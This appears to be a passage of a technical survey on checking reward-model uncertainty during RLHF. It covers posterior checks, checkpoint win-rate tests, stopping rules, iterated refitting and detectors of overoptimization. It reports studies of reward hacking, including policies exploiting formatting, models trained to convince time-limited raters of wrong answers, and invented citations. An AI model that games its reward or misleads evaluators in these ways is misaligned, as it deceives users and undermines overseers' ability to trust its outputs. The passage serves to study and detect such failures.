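For the split raters, λ = 1/20 gives the posterior exactly the right width. It weights each rater's 20 labels as one, which raises the standard deviation from 0.02 to 0.10. But the posterior is still centered on 0.85. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) shows that tempered posteriors in general concentrate around the same value as ordinary ones. With enough data, the tempered posterior will therefore become just as narrow around the same wrong value.

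Using one λ for everything is also a crude correction. Suppose the raters disagree about length but all dislike factual errors equally, with independent noise in each label. Setting λ to 1/20 corrects the uncertainty about length but makes the uncertainty about factual errors 4.5 times too large. A pessimistic reward would then penalize accurate answers for uncertainty that the data had already removed.

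Choosing λ is difficult too. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) reviews methods that refit the model many times or estimate quantities that are hard to estimate in large models. It proposes using the smallest λ for which a posterior predictive check on the log-likelihood still passes at the 10 percent level. This improved predictions in all the paper's examples, which used one model of how word meanings change. The paper offers no theoretical guarantee and says it is easy to construct cases where the method fails. The split raters are such a case, because the log-likelihood of their labels depends only on how many choices were brief. It therefore contains no information about the split and can't lead the developer to 1/20.

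When a developer finds too much variation between raters, it is better to fix the assumption that failed, which they can do by giving each rater a separate reward difference and estimating how these differences vary across the population. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes such extra parameters as a way to absorb a model's errors, but also cautions that large numbers of them make inference require more computation. The new model would show that raters fall into two groups, which a single reward difference of 0.85 would hide. The developer could then train the policy to ask users how much detail they want.

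The developer should then check the expanded model on raters it has not seen. Simulating new labels for the existing raters tests only whether the model describes those people. Dutta and Moran found a similar problem in models where each observation has its own hidden variables. Checks were miscalibrated when the simulations reused the hidden variables of existing observations, because this left out the variation between observations.

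### What a passing check proves

A pass means the real data look typical of the model's simulations in the respects the developer chose to examine. After one of their models passed with a p-value of 74 percent, Gelman and colleagues wrote that this "says nothing about the correctness of the model". The model might have failed a check that used a different statistic, as happened with the split raters.

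Even if a model passes every possible check, it has been tested only on the kinds of comparison in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data". Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer A to B, 70 percent prefer B to C, and 70 percent prefer C to A, but the developer has collected 1,000 labels for each of the first two pairs and none for the third. The Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly, with a reward difference of 0.85 for each labeled pair, and no statistic calculated from the 2,000 labels could reveal that raters prefer C to A.

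For the third pair, the model adds the two differences and predicts that 84 percent of raters prefer A to C, with a 95 percent interval from 82 to 87 percent. The true figure is 30 percent. If C is a style of response that the policy has not produced, the developer can find the error only by generating examples and asking people to compare them with A.

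## Testing the uncertainty estimates during optimization

The most direct test of the uncertainty estimates is to sample responses from the policy at several points in training, ask people to compare them with the starting policy's responses, and check whether the results match the posterior's predictions. If the posterior is correct, the results should match on average however far the policy has moved, because selecting responses by score doesn't bias a correct posterior mean. A developer can't run this test on held-out preferences, because they contain few of the new kinds of response that optimization produces.

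### The procedure

The developer should settle all of these steps before training starts.

1. Choose checkpoints by KL divergence from the starting policy, such as 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25.
2. At each checkpoint, draw 16 responses to each of 200 new prompts. Keep the one that scores highest on the reward used in training, and one picked at random.
3. Pair each kept response with one from the starting policy. Record the posterior's predicted win rate for the top-scoring set and for the random set, each with a standard error.
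4. Ask raters to compare the pairs in random order, without telling them which policy wrote which response.
5. Compare predicted and observed win rates for each set, and again within bands of predicted reward.
6. Apply a stopping rule, such as pausing training when the posterior gives a gap as large as the observed one less than a 0.5 percent chance.

The suggested checkpoints are evenly spaced in the square root of the KL divergence because quality tends to change smoothly on that scale. The top-scoring responses matter because intervals that cover 90 percent of random responses can cover far fewer of the selected ones. These responses also preview what further training will favor. Picking the best of 16 moves the policy at most 1.8 nats beyond the checkpoint (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

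Win rates test the predictions for a whole set of responses. To check the intervals for single responses, the developer can collect numerical ratings and include the raters' variation in the intervals. If a score band contains 100 rated responses with independent errors, about 90 ratings should fall inside their 90 percent intervals, with a standard error of 3. A count of 78 in the top band would be a clear failure, even if coverage over all the bands looked acceptable.

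### A worked example

Suppose the posterior predicts that the top-scoring responses at one checkpoint will win 75 percent of comparisons, with a standard error of 3 points. Raters prefer them in 124 of 200 fresh comparisons, or 62 percent. The observed rate has a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38/200) ≈ 3.4 points

The combined standard error is √(3² + 3.4²), or about 4.5 points, so the gap of 13 points is about 2.9 standard errors. If the posterior were right, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 0.4 percent of the time.

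The responses are still better than the starting policy's, so optimization may not have gone too far yet. But the posterior's forecast was wrong, so the developer can no longer rely on it to decide how much further to optimize.

The developer has to calculate the 3 points from the posterior's joint predictions, by drawing a reward function, averaging its win probabilities over all 200 pairs, and repeating this many times to see how much the average varies. Suppose the predicted win probability for each pair has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. A correlation of 0.02 between the errors on any two pairs raises it to about 3.

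More labels help only up to a point. With 2,000 comparisons and the same win rates, the gap would be 4.1 standard errors. But a gap of 4 points would not be significant with any number of labels, because the posterior's own standard error is 3 points, so the gap could never exceed about 1.3 standard errors.

### Repeated looks

Five checkpoints with two sets of responses each make ten checks. If each check had an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. The simplest correction divides 5 percent by the number of planned checks, which gives the 0.5 percent limit in the stopping rule. This keeps the overall chance at 5 percent or less even though all the checks depend on the same posterior. The example's 0.4 percent is just below the limit, but it would not have stopped training if the developer had planned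 20 checks, because the limit would then have been 0.25 percent.

A developer who wants to look after every label can use a sequential test instead. Before collecting any labels, the developer names an alternative, such as a true win rate of 65 percent. After each comparison, they calculate

probability of all labels so far under the alternative / probability of the same labels under the posterior

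If the posterior is correct, this ratio averages 1 at every point, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20. In the example, it is about 60 after 200 comparisons.

These guarantees fail if the developer reuses labels. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. They note that the stated error rate of a standard or sequential statistical test no longer holds if the system chooses the best of several candidates before testing or reuses test items across rounds.

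The resulting bias can be large. When loops reused 16 test items, their final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. For loops that started from a competent instruction and used 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the search had not used removed the average bias, at a tenth of the search's cost. But individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The experiments tested instructions on automatically scored tasks, but the same selection problem applies to human win rates.

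For example, suppose ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 62 percent, and the developer releases the one that did best in its own 200 comparisons. Its observed win rate will be too high by about 5 points on average (1.54 standard errors of 3.4 points each). The developer needs a new set of labels for the chosen checkpoint to estimate its win rate without this bias.

### How to read a shortfall

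What to do about a disappointing result depends on how uncertain the posterior was. Suppose one mistaken belief affects every response equally, so the average reward difference is as uncertain as each individual difference. The predicted win rate of 75 percent corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, and the observed 62 percent corresponds to 0.49, so the reward model overstated the difference by 0.61.

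If the predicted win rate had a standard error of 12 points, the reward difference had a standard deviation of about 0.64. The gap is then about one combined standard error, which is unsurprising under the posterior. Subtracting one standard deviation would have removed the whole overstatement. The estimated uncertainty was high enough to indicate the problem, but the penalty was too weak to make the policy avoid these responses, so the developer should strengthen the penalty.

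With the original standard error of 3 points, the standard deviation was only 0.16, and removing the overstatement would require a penalty of 3.8 standard deviations. A multiplier that large would subtract 2.4 from the score of any response with an uncertainty of 0.64, which would rule out many good unfamiliar responses. The uncertainty estimate has failed in this case, so the developer should stop relying on it and look for the cause, such as a missing feature or an error shared by the whole ensemble.

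If the top-scoring responses are worse than predicted and the random ones aren't, the policy's typical response may still be as good as predicted, but further training will probably make overrated responses more common. If both groups fall short by the same amount from the first checkpoint onward, the cause may be a change in the prompts or the raters. A shortfall that grows with KL divergence is stronger evidence that optimization is the cause.

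A single error in the reward model can cause shortfalls at several checkpoints, so the developer should compare the shortfalls with the posterior's joint prediction for all the checkpoints.

### An early comparison with human raters

No one appears to have published this full test for a reward model's posterior. The closest experiment is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with two models at a time, including snapshots from different points in training, and choose the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices to Elo scores, the scale used for chess ratings, and compared them with the reward model's predictions.

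Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated on held-out comparisons, but the reward model's predictions for the policy snapshots were significantly too high. Good calibration on held-out data therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions for an optimized policy. The reward model gave no uncertainty estimates, so the experiment tested only its predictions, not intervals around them.

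Part of the gap arose because the predictions and the human tests used different conversations. For the predictions, each snapshot wrote one reply at the end of an existing conversation. In the human tests, the models being compared had also written the earlier replies. When Bai and colleagues applied the reward model to the conversations that crowdworkers had seen, a significant part of the gap disappeared. A developer should therefore calculate predictions for exactly the pairs that raters will judge. Otherwise, a change in the prompts can be mistaken for a failure of the posterior.

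Adding up reward differences can also make predicted win rates too extreme. If one checkpoint scores 2 points above a second, and the second scores 2 points above a third, the model predicts a win rate of 88 percent for each of those pairs and 98 percent for the first against the third. Bai and colleagues expected the true win rate of the first against the third to be lower, even if the other two predictions were right. Comparing each checkpoint directly with the starting policy tests these summed predictions, and also comparing neighboring checkpoints shows where they go wrong.

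### Warning signs between rounds of labeling

Human labels take time, so a developer needs faster signals to watch while waiting for them. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against one model while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the held-out one.

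Disagreement between the two models is a useful warning sign, but continued agreement is weak evidence of safety because, as Bai and colleagues warn, both models may fail in the same ways.

Another signal is how unusual the policy's responses have become. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short list of features, discarding information that doesn't help predict preferences. They calculated the mean m and covariance C of these features over the starting policy's responses. For a new response with features s, the squared distance from the mean is

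d² = (s − m)′C⁻¹(s − m)

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's responses vary little. If the features are normally distributed, d² follows a known distribution, so the developer can calculate the probability that the starting policy would produce a response at least that far out. The warning measure is the share of responses for which this probability is below 1 percent. This share should be about 1 percent if the policy hasn't changed.

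Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, the share of outliers in InfoRM's features stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Responses that GPT-4 flagged for excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition were much farther from the mean than other responses. But outliers in the ordinary reward model's own features did not reliably match the flagged responses, so a developer would have to train a model like InfoRM to use this method.

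GPT-4 checked for a list of known problems, so these results don't show whether the measure would detect a failure that nobody had listed. A new and better style could also count as an outlier. Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training and found few outliers afterward, but this is partly because the penalty directly discourages them. On most of the test sets, GPT-4 preferred the policies trained with the penalty to those trained without it, which is better evidence for the penalty.

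The derivation of the penalty as a form of pessimism about uncertain rewards assumes that the two responses in a preference pair are independent. But two responses to the same prompt usually share features such as topic and language, so the distance, like AdvPO's penalty, can be small where the preference data leave the reward unknown.

A developer can also test whether a reward model's scores reflect better content or exploitable features. Afrin and Shihab describe stress tests by Akter and colleagues that do this by making controlled changes to responses. For example, a developer could turn a policy's lists into plain paragraphs without changing the information. If the policy's score had risen by 1.0 during training and the rewriting lowered it by 0.6, more than half the gain would depend on formatting. The test needs no new preference labels, but someone has to think of the feature first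 and confirm that the edit leaves the quality unchanged.

An earlier version of that work by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, tested automatic detectors in games and simulated control tasks instead. On 2,156 episodes labeled by experts, the detectors caught about 82 percent of the reward hacking cases, and about 78 percent of their alarms were correct. Two of the six detectors compare the proxy reward with the true objective, so a developer would have to collect fresh labels to use them for open-ended writing.

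### Training on the new labels

After using a batch of labels as a test, the developer can add it to the training data. Each refitted model then needs a new test batch.

Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies about once a week for roughly five weeks, using comparisons of the latest policies' responses. In a controlled experiment, they trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons of early responses, and another with the same number of comparisons from a mix of early and newer responses. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit of updating didn't come only from having more data.

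Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied refitting the reward model over four rounds, using a 410-million-parameter policy and labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, they had the latest policy write pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and optimized a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round's policy restarted from the original policy.

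Training the reward model on all the data collected so far worked best. Using only the newest 1,000 comparisons also worked much better than the first round, which suggests that responses from the current policy are valuable on their own. The gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method. Human labelers can tire or change their standards, unlike the gold model, so refitting with human labels could work less well.

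Wolf and colleagues also found that an overoptimized policy is hard to repair, which is another reason to check early. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had newer data. After a failed check, a developer should refit the reward model and restart from the original policy, or at least from a checkpoint that passed.

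### When the raters are wrong too

Fresh labels can't reveal an error that the raters share with the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives direct evidence. People had limited time, for example 3 to 10 minutes, to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long passages and by 18.3 percent on programming problems.

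For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct both before and after training. Raters approve 90 percent of the correct answers both times, but they approve 30 percent of the wrong answers before training and 50 percent after. Overall approval rises from 60 to 70 percent with no improvement in accuracy. A reward model that had learned the raters' habits could predict this rise perfectly and pass every test. A close match between predicted and observed win rates therefore shows that the posterior describes these raters' choices, which may differ from what they would choose if they had time to check the answers.

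Bai and colleagues saw signs of the same weakness. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons. Some of this disagreement was probably about taste, but a broken link is an error anyone can find by clicking on it.

The remedy is to use a second anchor that is less likely to make the raters' mistakes.

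| Anchor | Cost of each extra label | Independence from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | Very low once it exists | High, but only for qualities it can check |
| Experts with time and sources | Highest | Fairly high on facts, lower on taste |
| The usual raters | Moderate | Low for mistakes they also made in the preference data |
| Held-out reward model or AI judge | Low | Often low, because of shared data or pretraining |

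An exact checker can be useful even when it covers only part of what matters. For legal answers, a program could look up every cited case in a database. This would expose a policy that had learned to invent cases, and experts could then spend their time judging the arguments, which the program couldn't do. The checker could still miss bad citations, because a program that confirms only that a case exists would accept a real case with no bearing on the question.

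Experts may disagree with the usual raters even before optimization begins. To avoid attributing this disagreement to optimization, the developer can first ask the experts to compare top-scoring and random responses from the starting policy. If the reward model already overstates the experts' preference for the top-scoring responses, only an increase in this overstatement at later checkpoints is evidence of further exploitation.

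A developer can also use a cheap judge to get a more precise estimate from the same number of expert labels. The judge labels 10,000 pairs, and experts label a random 200 of them. The estimate is the judge's win rate on all the pairs, plus a correction equal to the experts' win rate on the 200 minus the judge's win rate on the same 200. The correction removes the judge's average bias, whatever caused it. If the experts' win rate is 62 percent and the judge agrees with them on 90 percent of pairs, the standard error is about 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 from the 200 expert labels alone. Without the judge, experts would have to label about 450 pairs to get the same precision.

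Each checkpoint needs a new expert sample, because the policy may have learned new ways to get high scores from the judge. Afrin and Shihab consider their two-anchor estimate of shared error most credible when the anchors work differently, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge. Two language-model judges would be cheaper, but both could accept the same persuasive wrong answer.
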